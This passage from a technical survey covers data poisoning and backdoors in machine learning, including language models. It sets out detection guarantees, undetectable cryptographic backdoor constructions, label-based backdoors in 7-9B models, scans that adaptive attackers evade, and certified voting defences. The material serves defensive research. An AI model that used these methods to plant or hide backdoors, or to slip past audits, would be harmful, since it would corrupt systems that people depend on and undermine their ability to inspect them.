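- Some filters assume that poison does not help the model classify clean images. Clean-label poison can break this assumption.
- Voting methods assume that a model can do well using only features shared by many examples. Real datasets contain rare features that matter for accuracy.

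### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, which they tie to the attacker's own goal. They define a feature φ as any yes-or-no property of an image, such as "contains a red square". Let g(k) be the model's average score on images with that feature when exactly k of its training images have it. The score measures how strongly the model favours the image's given label, and the image being scored is left out of training. The feature's strength is the effect of one more such image:

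s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

If increasing the number of training images with a red square from 100 to 101 raises the score from 2.0 to 2.3, the square's strength at 100 is 0.3. Pictures with grass form a weak feature, while pictures of a rare dog breed form a strong one because training on one of them helps the model a lot with the others.

Detection assumes that the trigger is stronger, by some margin δ, than any other feature that appears in the same number of images. For a backdoor to work, the trigger must go from having no effect on the model's output to controlling it, so g must rise steeply somewhere. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that if a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to flag the planted one first.

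To measure strength, they train many models on random halves of the dataset. For each image i, they then estimate a weight w_ij, the amount that including image j in training adds to the score on image i. The strength of a feature shared by a set V of p images is approximately

(1/p) Σ_{i in V} [average of w_ij over j in V − average of w_ij over j outside V]

If the images in V raise one another's scores by 0.030 on average, and images outside V raise them by 0.001, the strength is 0.029. The defender looks for the set of p images with the highest strength.

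The guarantee is that this set consists of exactly the images with the trigger, provided that

δ > 2pC√ε · n^(1/4)

Here n is the size of the dataset, C is a constant and ε is the mean squared error of the weights as predictors of the model's scores. This guarantee is stronger than any from a feature audit, because it rules out both missed poison and false alarms.

However, the defender would have to know p, and finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. A commercial solver took several days on one instance, even after the researchers simplified the problem. They therefore used a faster search, which the guarantee does not cover. It starts from a random set and keeps swapping images while the total improves. They ran it 1,000 times for each of several values of p and deleted the images it selected most often.

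Khaddaj and colleagues tested eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and trained 100,000 models for each. When they used the true list of poisoned images to check the assumption, seven attacks gave an AUROC between 0.970 and 0.999. The eighth, in which 5% of images had false labels, gave 0.609. Its models were trained on half of the data, and half of the poison was already enough to plant the backdoor fully, so adding one more poisoned image had no effect and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data raised the AUROC to 0.993, but a real owner would not have known that the first setting was wrong.

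The faster search had an AUROC between 0.744 and 0.955. After the researchers deleted the highest-scoring 10% of images, or 20% for the eighth attack, retrained models classified 83.1% to 85.1% of triggered images correctly, compared with 10.7% to 75.6% without a defence. When 1.5% of the data was poisoned, at least 4,250 of the 5,000 deleted images were clean.

The guarantee is less useful for certifying a dataset than for cleaning it. Even a clean dataset has a strongest feature, so the search always returns some images. By the theorem, these are the poisoned images if the dataset contains a backdoor that meets the assumption, but the owner can't use the theorem to determine whether there is a backdoor.

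### Backdoors that cryptography hides

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a more powerful attacker in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. A bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it get the decision it wants on any application by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount.

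The paper defines undetectability by comparing the backdoored model with one that the company trained honestly. A backdoor is undetectable if no algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem, can tell the two apart noticeably better than by guessing. The definition has two versions:

- Black-box undetectability applies to a detector that can only submit inputs and read the answers.
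- White-box undetectability applies to a detector that can also read the model's full description, including every parameter.

The black-box construction works on any model and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The company adds a check to the model that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. Ordinary inputs fail the check and get the usual answer, while a valid signature activates the backdoor. Nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered and original models differ. The proof assumes, as most cryptography does, the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

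The white-box construction applies to a simpler kind of model that uses random Fourier features. Each feature is cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)), where x is the input and g is a list of random numbers. Training adjusts only the weights that combine the features. The company draws the lists g from a distribution with a hidden pattern, so that adding the key to x changes each ⟨g, x⟩ by a whole number plus about one half. Since cos(2π(t + n + ½)) = −cos(2πt) for any whole number n, every feature changes sign, and so does the model's answer.

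Suppose a company trains a model for a bank, running the specified algorithm on the bank's own data and tampering only with the random numbers. The bank may inspect the model, the training data and the random numbers. To distinguish the tampered numbers from untampered ones, it would have to solve a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any feasible computation. Detection methods such as spectral signatures and SPECTRE would therefore fail too.

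The training data in this attack is clean, so a certificate that it contains no poison would be true even though the model has a backdoor. The result therefore doesn't show that poisoned data can be undetectable. Someone who only adds examples controls neither the random numbers nor the parameters, and the owner can read every example they added. An owner who trains the model with their own random numbers prevents the white-box attack.

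Goldwasser and colleagues remark, but do not prove, that defences such as spectral signatures suggest poisoning strategies are unlikely to be undetectable by their definition. Qi and colleagues later hid poison from those same defences, but evading three known methods is much easier than evading every efficient algorithm.

### Judging one input at a time

A backdoor that nobody can find in a model might still be recognisable when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this situation as a game between an attacker and a defender:

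1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a yes-or-no function f from some class F.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from F. It must differ from f at x*, but on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must say which.

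The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if the defender has a strategy that wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. The defender can read the function it receives and draw more inputs from the distribution.

The trigger must be chosen at random, and the attacker must choose f before seeing it. Otherwise the attacker could start with a function that already treats x* as an exception and "insert a backdoor" by removing it. The original and altered functions would then look alike, and the defender could only guess.

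With unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on d, the VC dimension of F, which is the largest number of points that functions in F can label in every possible way. For example, the set of rules that label every number above some cut-off "yes" and all others "no" has a VC dimension of 1. These rules can give any single number either label, but none of them can label 3 "yes" and 5 "no". The defender's best chance of winning is the larger of ½ and 1 − Θ(dε), where Θ means "up to a constant factor".

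The defender wins by learning many replacements for f, each from a small sample of the suspect function's answers. Most of these samples are too small to include an input that the attacker changed. The defender rejects the suspect input if most of the replacements disagree with the suspect function on it. The proof shows that the chance of an error is at most about 15dε. When d is 10 and ε is one in 10,000, this is 1.5%. When d is a million, as it could easily be for a neural network, the bound is better than guessing only if the attacker changes fewer than one input in 30 million.

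A defender with realistic computing power has weaker guarantees. Christiano and colleagues prove that a class of functions is efficiently defendable if an efficient algorithm can learn it from examples. Defence can also be easier than learning. In a small decision tree with evenly distributed inputs, the defender only has to check how many splits an input passes through before reaching an output, because a rare exception must sit at the end of a long branch.

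They also prove that polynomial-size circuits, a class broad enough to include most practical programs, are not efficiently defendable. The proof assumes one-way functions and a form of obfuscation that rewrites a program so that nobody can feasibly tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. The attacker changes the program's output on a single input, the trigger, and uses the obfuscation to hide the change. An efficient defender given both the program and the trigger can then do no better than guess whether the program has a backdoor.

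### Backdoors planted through labels

An attacker in that game writes the altered function directly, while a poisoner has to get an ordinary training process to learn it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that this limits what the poisoner can hide. The proof covers attacks in which the secret rule for recognising triggers reaches the model only through the labels of its training examples. In a language model, a label is the response paired with a prompt.

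An attacker who plants a rule by training on labelled examples can only plant one that training can learn from those examples. A defender with an equally large sample of triggers and non-triggers can therefore run the same training and recover the rule about as accurately as the attacker planted it.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input x was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the rule was

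x is a trigger if (w₁x₁ + … + w₁₆x₁₆) mod 1,024 ≥ 512

The attacker kept the weights w secret. In the easy version, one weight was 1 and the rest were 0, so the rule depended on a single secret position. In the hard version, all the weights were random. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Rule, with 10,000 triggers | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
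| Random weights | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With random weights, the models memorised the poison without learning the rule, classifying 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly but doing no better than chance on new ones.

The theorem is about recovering the trigger rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists, and it assumes that the defender already has labelled triggers. The owner of a poisoned dataset has the attacker's examples, but they are unmarked and mixed in with the rest. The theorem also does not cover attacks that tailor the training inputs to a secret, as many clean-label attacks do.

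In one test, Kaneko used an existing method to search the backdoored model for likely triggers. When the trigger was a combination of up to eight phrases, the search gave the defender good enough examples to recover the rule. With ten phrases, most attempts did not recover it within the limit of 10,000 examples. The search also required knowing which response the backdoor produced.

### Whether the results conflict

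The proofs answer different questions and give the defender different resources.

| Result | What the attacker controls | What the defender has | Defender's computing power | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Esfandiari and colleagues | Existing training examples | Clean data and a suspect input | Polynomial time | Do the two datasets support different labels for this input? |
| Khaddaj and colleagues, guarantee | Some images and labels | The suspect data and the number of poisoned images | Enough for an NP-hard problem | Which images are poisoned, if some are? |
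| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | Random numbers used in training | The model and its data, but no trigger | Polynomial time | Does this model have a backdoor? |
| Christiano and colleagues | The whole model | The model, random inputs and a suspect input | Unlimited or polynomial time | Is this input a trigger? |
| Kaneko | Labels | The model and labelled triggers | Polynomial time | What is the trigger rule? |

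Most of the apparent disagreement comes down to whether the person checking has clean data. In the hat example, someone who has only the altered pictures cannot tell whether an attacker added the hats. If they also have the earlier dataset, they can train a second model on it and see that this model doesn't label a horse in a hat as a cat. The Conformal Separability Test would flag that horse, but it might also do so after an honest update that added real photographs of cats in hats, because it detects changes in the data regardless of their cause.

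Having a clean original function would also make Christiano and colleagues' game trivial for the defender, who could run both functions on the suspect input and reject it if the answers differed, however well the attacker had obfuscated the program. In the voting strategy, the defender tries to rebuild the missing original, which fails when the original is too hard to learn.

The defender's computing power explains less of the disagreement. It matters for the cryptographic backdoors, which a defender with unlimited time could expose, but no amount of computing could reveal who made each of two identical datasets.

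None of these results proves that an efficient check can find all poison in a dataset without a clean comparison or an assumption about the attack. Nor do they prove that, once the defender makes such an assumption, a poisoner who only adds examples can hide them from every efficient check. In practice, what a dataset's buyer can check depends on whether a trustworthy earlier version exists. If that version covers the same files, a direct comparison will find every change. If it is only a sample from the same source, the buyer can use a statistical test, but needs inputs that trigger the attack and has to decide whether any difference is malicious.

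## What a scan that finds nothing proves

A buyer without a trustworthy earlier version of the data has to rely on a scan of the data itself. The scan often finds nothing, and the value of that result depends on how likely the scan was to find poison if there was any.

### Reading documents at random

Suppose a set of 10 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, the number that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments. One document in 40,000 is then poisoned. If someone reads n documents chosen at random, the chance of meeting no poison is about

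(1 − 1/40,000)ⁿ

This falls to 5% when n is about 120,000. At a minute per document, reading them would take 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work for one person.

A reader who finds nothing in those 120,000 documents can say with 95% confidence that the set contains fewer than about 250 poisoned ones. This is a weak form of claim B, since 250 is already enough to do harm. Ruling out 10 or more poisoned documents with the same confidence would take a sample of about 2.6 million. If the set contained only one poisoned document, someone would have to read 95% of the set to have a 95% chance of finding it.

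These figures are correct only if the reader recognises every poisoned document in the sample. If the reader recognises half of them, the sample has to double to 240,000. If every poisoned document looks harmless, no sample is large enough.

Veterinary researchers have the same problem when they try to show that a herd or country is free of an infection. According to *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, absolute proof would require testing every animal with a perfect test. They therefore accept a stated level of confidence, and *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* lists formulas that account for a test that misses some infected animals.

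### Running a detector over the whole set

A detector can score all 10 million documents. If it has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, it flags about 238 of the 250 poisoned documents and about 100,000 clean ones. It leaves about 12 poisoned documents in the set.

Such a detector makes poison much easier to find. About one flagged document in 420 is poisoned, so someone who reads 1,300 randomly chosen flagged documents has a 95% chance of finding a poisoned one. Without the detector, they would have to read 120,000 documents for the same chance. As with images, the number of flags is weak evidence of whether there is any poison, because 250 poisoned documents raise the expected total by 235, while chance alone typically moves it by about 315.

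The owner could delete everything the detector flags, which would remove 1% of the data. Souly and colleagues found that 100 poisoned documents were too few to plant their backdoor, so the 12 survivors would probably do nothing. But an attacker who expects the filter can add more poisoned documents, and would need 5,000 for 250 to survive, which is still only 0.05% of the set.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, make a similar calculation for a much better filter, which catches 99.9% of the poison and never flags a clean document. They assume that the model is trained on 100 trillion tokens and that 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each are enough to plant a backdoor. The attacker would then need about 287 million tokens of poison, or 0.00029% of the training data. If the filter caught 99%, about 29 million tokens would be enough. The calculation assumes that 250 documents would still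 work on a model nearly 400 times the size of the largest that Souly and colleagues tested, which nobody has shown.

### Testing a scan with planted poison

An auditor can measure a scan's true positive rate by planting poisoned examples, running the scan and counting how many it finds. Banerjee and Aarne call this canary testing. They also recommend it as a check on the filter itself, because someone may have tampered with a filter that starts to miss examples it should catch.

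If the scan's true miss rate is m, the chance that it finds all 300 planted examples is (1 − m)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when m is about 1%. If it does find all 300, the auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most about 1%. When a scan finds all n planted examples and n is large, this upper limit is roughly 3/n. If the scan misses three of the 300, the limit rises to about 2.6%.

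This limit applies only to the kind of poison the auditor planted. Testing the scan on three hundred documents from one attack gives a lot of evidence about how well it detects other documents from that attack, but almost none about a different attack. The auditor also has to fix the threshold before the test. Otherwise the auditor can easily adjust the scan until it finds every planted document, and the count no longer measures how the scan would do on new examples.

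Miss rates can differ greatly between kinds of poison. Draganov and colleagues gave a language-model judge a description of two attacks that hide information in ordinary-looking answers to multiple-choice questions. For each attack, the judge removed all 1,035 poisoned examples and kept all 1,035 clean ones, which limits its miss rate on that attack to about 0.3%. On Phantom Transfer, a similarly informed judge had missed at least 94%. The judges used different models, but the gap is too large to ignore. Applying the 0.3% figure to Phantom Transfer would have understated the miss rate by a factor of more than 300.

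An auditor who plants their own poison will tend to plant kinds they already know how to find. A better test would have an outside team choose the attacks and keep the choice secret until the scan is over. Banerjee and Aarne propose such exercises, in which the US government would have private security companies try to poison leading AI models. The results would still cover only attacks those companies thought of.

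### How a clean scan changes the odds

A detector with a 1% false positive rate always flags something, so a scan that "finds nothing" usually means that people reviewed the flagged documents and confirmed none as poison. Let π be the probability that the set was poisoned before the scan, and m the probability that the whole procedure finds nothing in a poisoned set. If the reviewers never mistake a clean document for poison, Bayes' rule gives the probability of poisoning after a clean scan:

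πm / (πm + 1 − π)

The table compares a procedure that misses 1% of poisoned sets with one that misses 90%.

| Probability before the scan | After a clean scan, m = 1% | After a clean scan, m = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 47.4% |

With the lower miss rate, a clean scan is strong evidence even for someone who began with serious doubts, but with the higher rate it provides almost none. Vets use the same rule. *Serosurveillance and participatory disease surveillance of Peste des Petits Ruminants* applies it to negative samples from Georgia and Armenia to estimate the probability that the two countries were free of this disease of sheep and goats.

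Calculating m from the detector's miss rate for single documents would be wrong, because it assumes that each document escapes independently. Documents from one attack resemble one another, and whatever hides one of them from the detector will probably hide the rest, so a scan may well find most of an attack's poison or none of it. If each of 250 poisoned documents had an independent 5% chance of escaping, the chance that all of them escaped would be 0.05²⁵⁰, which is effectively zero, but the real chance could be much higher. An average true positive rate of 95% could mean that a detector finds 95% of the poison from every attack, or that it finds all the poison from 19 attacks and none from the twentieth.

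An auditor doesn't know which attack to expect, so both columns of the table may apply at once. Suppose the auditor puts the chance of poisoning at 10% before the scan, split evenly between kinds that the scan misses 1% of the time and untested kinds that it misses 90% of the time. After a clean scan, the chance of poisoning is 4.8%, and almost all of that comes from the untested kinds. If the scan were perfect on the tested kinds, the figure would still be 4.8%. Testing the scan on another thousand planted examples of the same attack would therefore barely lower the risk, while a different check that caught half of the untested kinds would cut it roughly in half.

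The 90% figure is an assumption that no experiment can measure, because it describes attacks the auditor hasn't thought of. So two honest auditors could draw quite different conclusions from the same clean scan.

### Judging a scan by the model it produces

Even for a known attack, the usual detection scores can rank the wrong scan higher, as AUROC did when Dey and Islam compared Confident Learning with their trimmed prototype audit. The table adds the other three audits they ran on the same frozen features for the dog-and-cat attack. Each audit deleted 2,728 of the 50,000 images, and they then retrained the model. The "graded neighbour score" uses the neighbours' similarity instead of just counting their labels.

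| Audit | AUROC | AUPRC | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded neighbour score | 0.971 | 0.424 | 56.9% |
| Neighbour score | 0.967 | 0.348 | 53.6% |
| Confident Learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3% |
| Trimmed prototype score | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7% |
| Prototype score | 0.951 | 0.673 | 23.0% |

The two audits with the lowest AUROC gave the best protection. AUROC counts mistakes equally across the whole ranking, but the deletion removes only the top 5%, where Confident Learning had many more clean images mixed in with the poison. On the car-and-truck attack, Confident Learning also had the higher AUROC (0.961 against 0.959) but the lower AUPRC (0.480 against 0.789).

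AUPRC was a better guide than AUROC and correctly separated the two prototype audits from the rest. Dey and Islam argue that it misleads too, because the trimmed prototype audit had a higher AUPRC than the other but left slightly more of the attack. That difference in the remaining attack is only 2.7 percentage points, and the trimmed audit's result had a standard deviation of 2.5 points over three training runs. The difference could easily be chance, which makes the case against AUPRC much weaker than the case against AUROC.

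Retraining is a better test than a ranking because it measures the harm directly. A ranking gives every poisoned example equal weight, although some contribute more to a backdoor than others. Retraining also shows how much deleting the clean images reduces accuracy.

Testing a scan by retraining requires a full training run, which takes much longer than calculating a score, and the tester needs the trigger to measure attack success. An owner can therefore retrain to compare scans on poison they planted themselves, but cannot measure the success of an attack they don't know about.

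### Attackers who know the scan

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, showed how much a check's results can change when the attacker takes it into account. They studied five checks used for data sanitisation, which removes unusual examples before training. The checks flagged examples that were far from their class average, far from that average along the line joining the two class averages, far from their nearest neighbours, or outside the data's main patterns of variation, or that had a high training loss.

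Koh and colleagues found that none of the existing attacks they tried could evade these checks. They then designed attacks that took the checks into account. With the checks in place and 3% poison added, the new attacks raised the error rate of a spam filter from 3% to 24% and that of a film review classifier from 12% to 29%. The researchers concluded that tests against basic attacks can create a false sense of security.

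These attacks aimed to lower overall accuracy. They targeted simple linear classifiers, and the attacker had the clean training data and the test set. The same kind of reversal also occurs in targeted poisoning, but we can infer little about how much damage it would do there from these results.

Dey and Islam let an attacker calculate the prototype audit's score before choosing which dog and cat labels to change. The audit had been the best method in every earlier comparison, but here it found 1.4% of the changed labels, while the cruder neighbour score found 58.5%.

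The second figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the attacker was not trying to evade the neighbour score. Some separate evidence does suggest that the neighbour score is harder to evade. With equally strict limits on the scores, the attacker could find only five labels to change without exceeding the neighbour limit, compared with 579 for the prototype limit. The attacker was also weaker than a real one might be, since it could choose which images to relabel but not their new labels. Dey and Islam therefore regard their results as the most these audits could be expected to achieve.

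Dey and Islam tested whether an owner could surprise the attacker by announcing one audit and running another. They deleted 5% of the data using either the audit the attacker expected or the other one, then retrained.

| Audit the attacker tried to evade | Attack success, expected audit | Attack success, other audit |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour score | 13.8% | 15.8% |
| Prototype score | 24.2% | 22.2% |

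Switching made the result slightly worse in one case and slightly better in the other, and with three training runs each, the improvement could be due to chance. Deleting data with either audit lowered attack success by four or five points, so the attack succeeded less than 30% of the time even without an audit, compared with 94.7% when the attacker ignored detection. Most of the protection came from the limits the attacker accepted to stay hidden.

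### When removing more poison stops helping

In the second row of that table, the unexpected audit found 45.0% of the changed labels and the expected one found 28.4%, but attack success differed by only two points. Dey and Islam conclude that removal saturates, meaning that beyond some point, finding more poison no longer makes the model safer.

This can't hold up to complete removal of the poison. If an audit removed every poisoned example and kept enough clean ones, attack success would have to fall to the level of a model trained on clean data. The experiment is better evidence of a plateau, where an audit has removed much of the poison but left enough for the attack to work. In one of Khaddaj and colleagues' attacks, half of the poison was likewise enough to plant the backdoor fully.

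The evidence for the plateau is thin, since it comes from one attack on one pair of classes and both audits left more than half of the poison in place. If the plateau holds more widely, raising a scan's true positive rate from 30% to 45% may add no protection, while a later increase of the same size could remove the backdoor. An owner can't tell from the true positive rate alone which of these to expect.

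### What a scan report has to contain

Published research often omits the information needed to interpret a clean scan. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. About 58% of the defences had been tested against an informed attacker, and most of the papers did not discuss what the defence does when there is no attack.

A supplier's report would need to include at least the following before a buyer could treat "nothing found" as evidence:

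- **The attacks tested.** The report should name each kind of poison that the auditor planted, give the number of examples, and state whether anyone designed an attack to evade this particular scan. A long list can still be a narrow one. Abad and colleagues found that BadNets and Blend were the most common test attacks and that none of the five most common was newer than 2021.
- **The rates for each attack.** An average over several attacks can hide one that the scan misses completely. The rates should come from data like the buyer's and from repeated runs. When Abad and colleagues ran the same BadNets test ten times, attack success varied widely for more than half of the defences.
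- **The threshold and how the auditor chose it.** On the dog-and-cat attack, Dey and Islam's limit of 0.5 caught 67.7% of the poison with the neighbour score but 0.2% with the untrimmed prototype score. A threshold calculated from the spread of the neighbour scores caught 95.7%, with 5,917 flags instead of 2,728. An auditor can use any of these limits without knowing which images are poisoned, so the name of the method says very little without the threshold.
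- **The survivors.** The report should give the number of flagged examples, what the reviewers did with them, and how many poisoned examples could remain at the measured rates. If the supplier deleted the flagged examples, the report should also give the attack success rate of a model retrained after the same procedure on planted poison.
- **Controls with no poison.** The auditor should run the same scan on comparable clean data and report the number of flags. If the supplier also applied a defence, the report should show its effect on a clean set. Abad and colleagues applied 13 defences to unpoisoned CIFAR-100 at their default settings, and the models' average accuracy ranged from 3.6% to 82.4%.

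## Guarantees that a few poisoned examples cannot change a prediction

An owner who cannot show that a dataset is free of poison (claim A) can instead try to prove that up to k poisoned examples could not have changed a given prediction (claim C). Such a proof covers every attack that uses at most k poisoned examples, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

### Limiting the average damage

Early work aimed at a weaker guarantee, a limit on the model's average loss. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, considered an owner who deletes outliers and then trains a linear classifier. The attacker knows the whole procedure and adds εn poisoned examples to n clean ones, but only examples that pass the outlier filter affect the model. For any set of model parameters θ, define

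U(θ) = (average loss of θ on the clean data) + ε × (highest loss of θ on any example that could pass the filter)

The trained model has the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned data together, so the loss of any other θ is an upper limit on its loss, and the algorithm searches for the lowest such limit. Suppose some θ has an average clean loss of 0.05, the worst example that could pass the filter has a loss of 0.20, and ε is 0.3. Then no attack can push the trained model's average loss on the clean data above 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.11.

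This becomes a limit on errors in use only if there is enough clean data for the loss on the training set to match the loss on new examples, and if removing outliers from the clean data barely changes the model. The proof also requires a convex loss, which rules out neural networks.

Steinhardt and colleagues certified that, with a filter that used the true class averages, 30% added poison could not raise the error rate above 7% on handwritten 1s and 7s, or above 10% on pictures of dogs and fish. The same filter worked poorly on film reviews, where 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. In practice, the dataset's owner has to estimate the class averages from the poisoned data. When the filter used these estimates, 30% poison raised the error on the digits to 40%.

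Steinhardt and colleagues intended the bound for comparing defences at the design stage, because calculating it requires the clean data. It is also poorly suited to targeted poisoning, which barely changes the average loss. To defend against targeted poisoning, the owner needs a guarantee for individual predictions.

### Voting among models trained on separate data

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, provide one that works with neural networks. Their method, DPA, has three steps:

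1. Calculate a hash for each training example, a number that depends only on that example. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values. Divide the hash by k, the number of parts, and use the remainder to assign the example to a part.
2. Train one model on each part. Sort the examples and fix the random seed, so that the same part always produces the same model.
3. Let every model classify the input, and return the class with the most votes. If there is a tie, return the class with the lower number.

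Adding or removing a training example changes at most one vote, provided that each example's hash doesn't depend on the other examples. If the owner instead cut a list into equal blocks, one insertion could shift every later example and alter many models.

If class c wins with n_c votes, its certified radius is

ρ = ⌊(n_c − max_{c′≠c} (n_{c′} + 1[c′ < c])) / 2⌋

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, and 1[c′ < c] is 1 if the rival class has the lower number and so wins ties. Suppose 250 models classify a picture, with 160 votes for "stop", 70 for "speed limit" and 20 for other classes. The proof assumes the worst case, in which one poisoned example gives the attacker full control of one model's vote. Moving a vote from "stop" to "speed limit" narrows the gap by two votes, so 45 moves produce a tie at 115. If "stop" wins ties, the radius is 45. If "speed limit" wins them, the radius is (160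 − 70 − 1)/2 = 44.5, which rounds down to 44.

The radius counts additions and removals. Altering an image counts as removing the original and adding the new version, possibly in a different part, so a radius of 45 covers only 22 altered images. If the hash uses only the pixels, changing only a label leaves the image in the same part and so affects one vote. Identical copies also go to the same part, so a poisoned image that oversampling repeats 200 times still affects only one vote.

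The owner can calculate the radius from a poisoned training set. If the clean version differs from it by at most 45 additions and removals, an ensemble trained on the clean version would give the same answer. That answer could still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the ensemble classifies correctly with at least a given radius. In the table, the median radius is the number of changes at which certified accuracy is 50%.

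| Dataset | Changes covered | Models | Accuracy | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Additions and removals | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | Additions and removals | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| German traffic signs | Additions and removals | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | Additions and removals | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Additions and removals | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Label changes | 50 | 90.9% | 25 |
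| CIFAR-10 | Label changes | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |

The radius cannot exceed half the number of models, but using more models leaves each with less data. With 250 models on CIFAR-10, each learned from about 200 images and was right only 35% of the time. The models disagreed so often that the median radius fell.

The last two rows come from a variant that assumes the images are trustworthy and only the labels may be false. All the models share a feature extractor trained on every image without labels, and the method divides only the labels among them. This keeps accuracy close to 90%. The variant gives no guarantee against altered images, because they could affect every model through the shared extractor.

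Training the 50 CIFAR-10 models for the general method took about 75 minutes in total on one graphics processor, and the 3,000 MNIST models took about 13.5 hours. An owner can train them in parallel, but has to run every model for every prediction.

If each model needs m examples to be accurate, DPA can train N/m models on a set of N examples and guarantee a radius of at most N/(2m). *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on all defences. If the conjecture is correct, DPA with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. That still leaves room for improvement, and *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets larger radii by assigning each example to several models in a fixed pattern.

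### When the input carries a trigger

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that voting still protects against a backdoor if the trigger would have no effect on models trained on clean data. If the ensemble classifies a picture of a stop sign with a yellow sticker, and the certified radius for that picture exceeds the number of poisoned examples, the poison cannot have changed the answer. But a radius calculated for the same sign without the sticker gives no guarantee about the sign with it, and some patterns mislead even clean models, as the tennis ball did.

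Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *PECAN*, remove this assumption. Their method also tries to prove, for each model in the ensemble, that no change to the input within a set limit would alter its answer. If it cannot prove this for a model, it treats that model as abstaining and assumes that the attacker controls its vote. The radius is

⌊(N₁ − N₂ − N₃ − t) / 2⌋

Here N₁ and N₂ are the proven votes for the leading class and the runner-up, N₃ is the number of abstentions, and t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. In the stop-sign example, suppose the method can prove 140 of the 160 votes for "stop", 60 of the 70 for "speed limit" and all 20 other votes. The remaining 30 models abstain, so the radius falls from 45 to (140 − 60 − 30)/2 = 25.

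The guarantee covers only triggers within the chosen limit. In the main comparison with an earlier method, the attacker could change a single feature of the input, such as one pixel. For the visible patches of BadNets, the researchers used a different proof designed for patches, and average attack success fell from 90.2% to 0.7%. They did not count an abstention as a successful attack, so some of that fall may come from inputs on which the ensemble abstained.

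### Adding noise to the training set

Randomised smoothing is another way to establish claim C. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) considers an owner who flips each training label at random with probability q, trains a model, repeats this many times and takes the most common answer. A few malicious label changes would have little effect on that answer because so many labels are already being flipped at random.

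Suppose there are two classes and q is 0.4, so each label stays the same with probability 0.6. If an attacker changes one label, the probability of drawing any particular noisy training set rises or falls by a factor of at most 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If 1% of the models trained on noisy sets predict the losing class, then after r malicious changes at most 1.5^r % do. For nine changes that limit is 38%, which is below half, so nine changes cannot alter the majority prediction. A tighter calculation can certify more changes. Raising q towards 0.5 brings the factor closer to 1, which strengthens the guarantee but makes the labels less informative for training.

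For linear classifiers, Rosenfeld and colleagues can calculate the consensus without training thousands of models. Levine and Feizi compared this smoothing method with their own voting method. On CIFAR-10, the guarantee for the median image covered 175 label changes with smoothing and 392 with voting. On MNIST, smoothing covered fewer than 200 label changes, and its accuracy on clean data was below 60%.

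Smoothing the images is harder. Levine and Feizi describe a method that adds noise to the pixels and limits the total distortion across the training set. The largest certificate reported for this method on 13,007 images of 1s and 7s was two pixels. Neural networks also require sampling, since nobody can calculate their average behaviour exactly. According to Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, sampling methods typically require retraining thousands of models to certify one prediction. An owner can reuse those models for only a fixed number of predictions.

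### Following every possible training run

Voting and smoothing both replace the owner's normal training procedure, while Abstract Gradient Training keeps it. As Kim (2026) explains in *Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation*, the method carries bounds through each step of training so that they contain every set of parameters poisoning could have produced.

Suppose a model has one parameter and is trained on batches of 100 examples. Each example produces an adjustment between −1 and 1, and the parameter changes by half the average adjustment. If an attacker can replace two examples in a batch, each replacement can change the sum of the adjustments by at most 2. The average then changes by at most 0.04, so after the first step the parameter is within 0.02 of its clean value. From the second step on, the clean examples' adjustments are uncertain too, because they depend on the parameter,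 so the range of possible parameter values usually widens. If every value in the final range gives the same prediction, no attack within the limit could have changed that prediction.

The range also includes values that no attack could produce, so a prediction may be safe even though the method cannot prove it. This becomes more likely as the range widens.

### Guarantees for generated text

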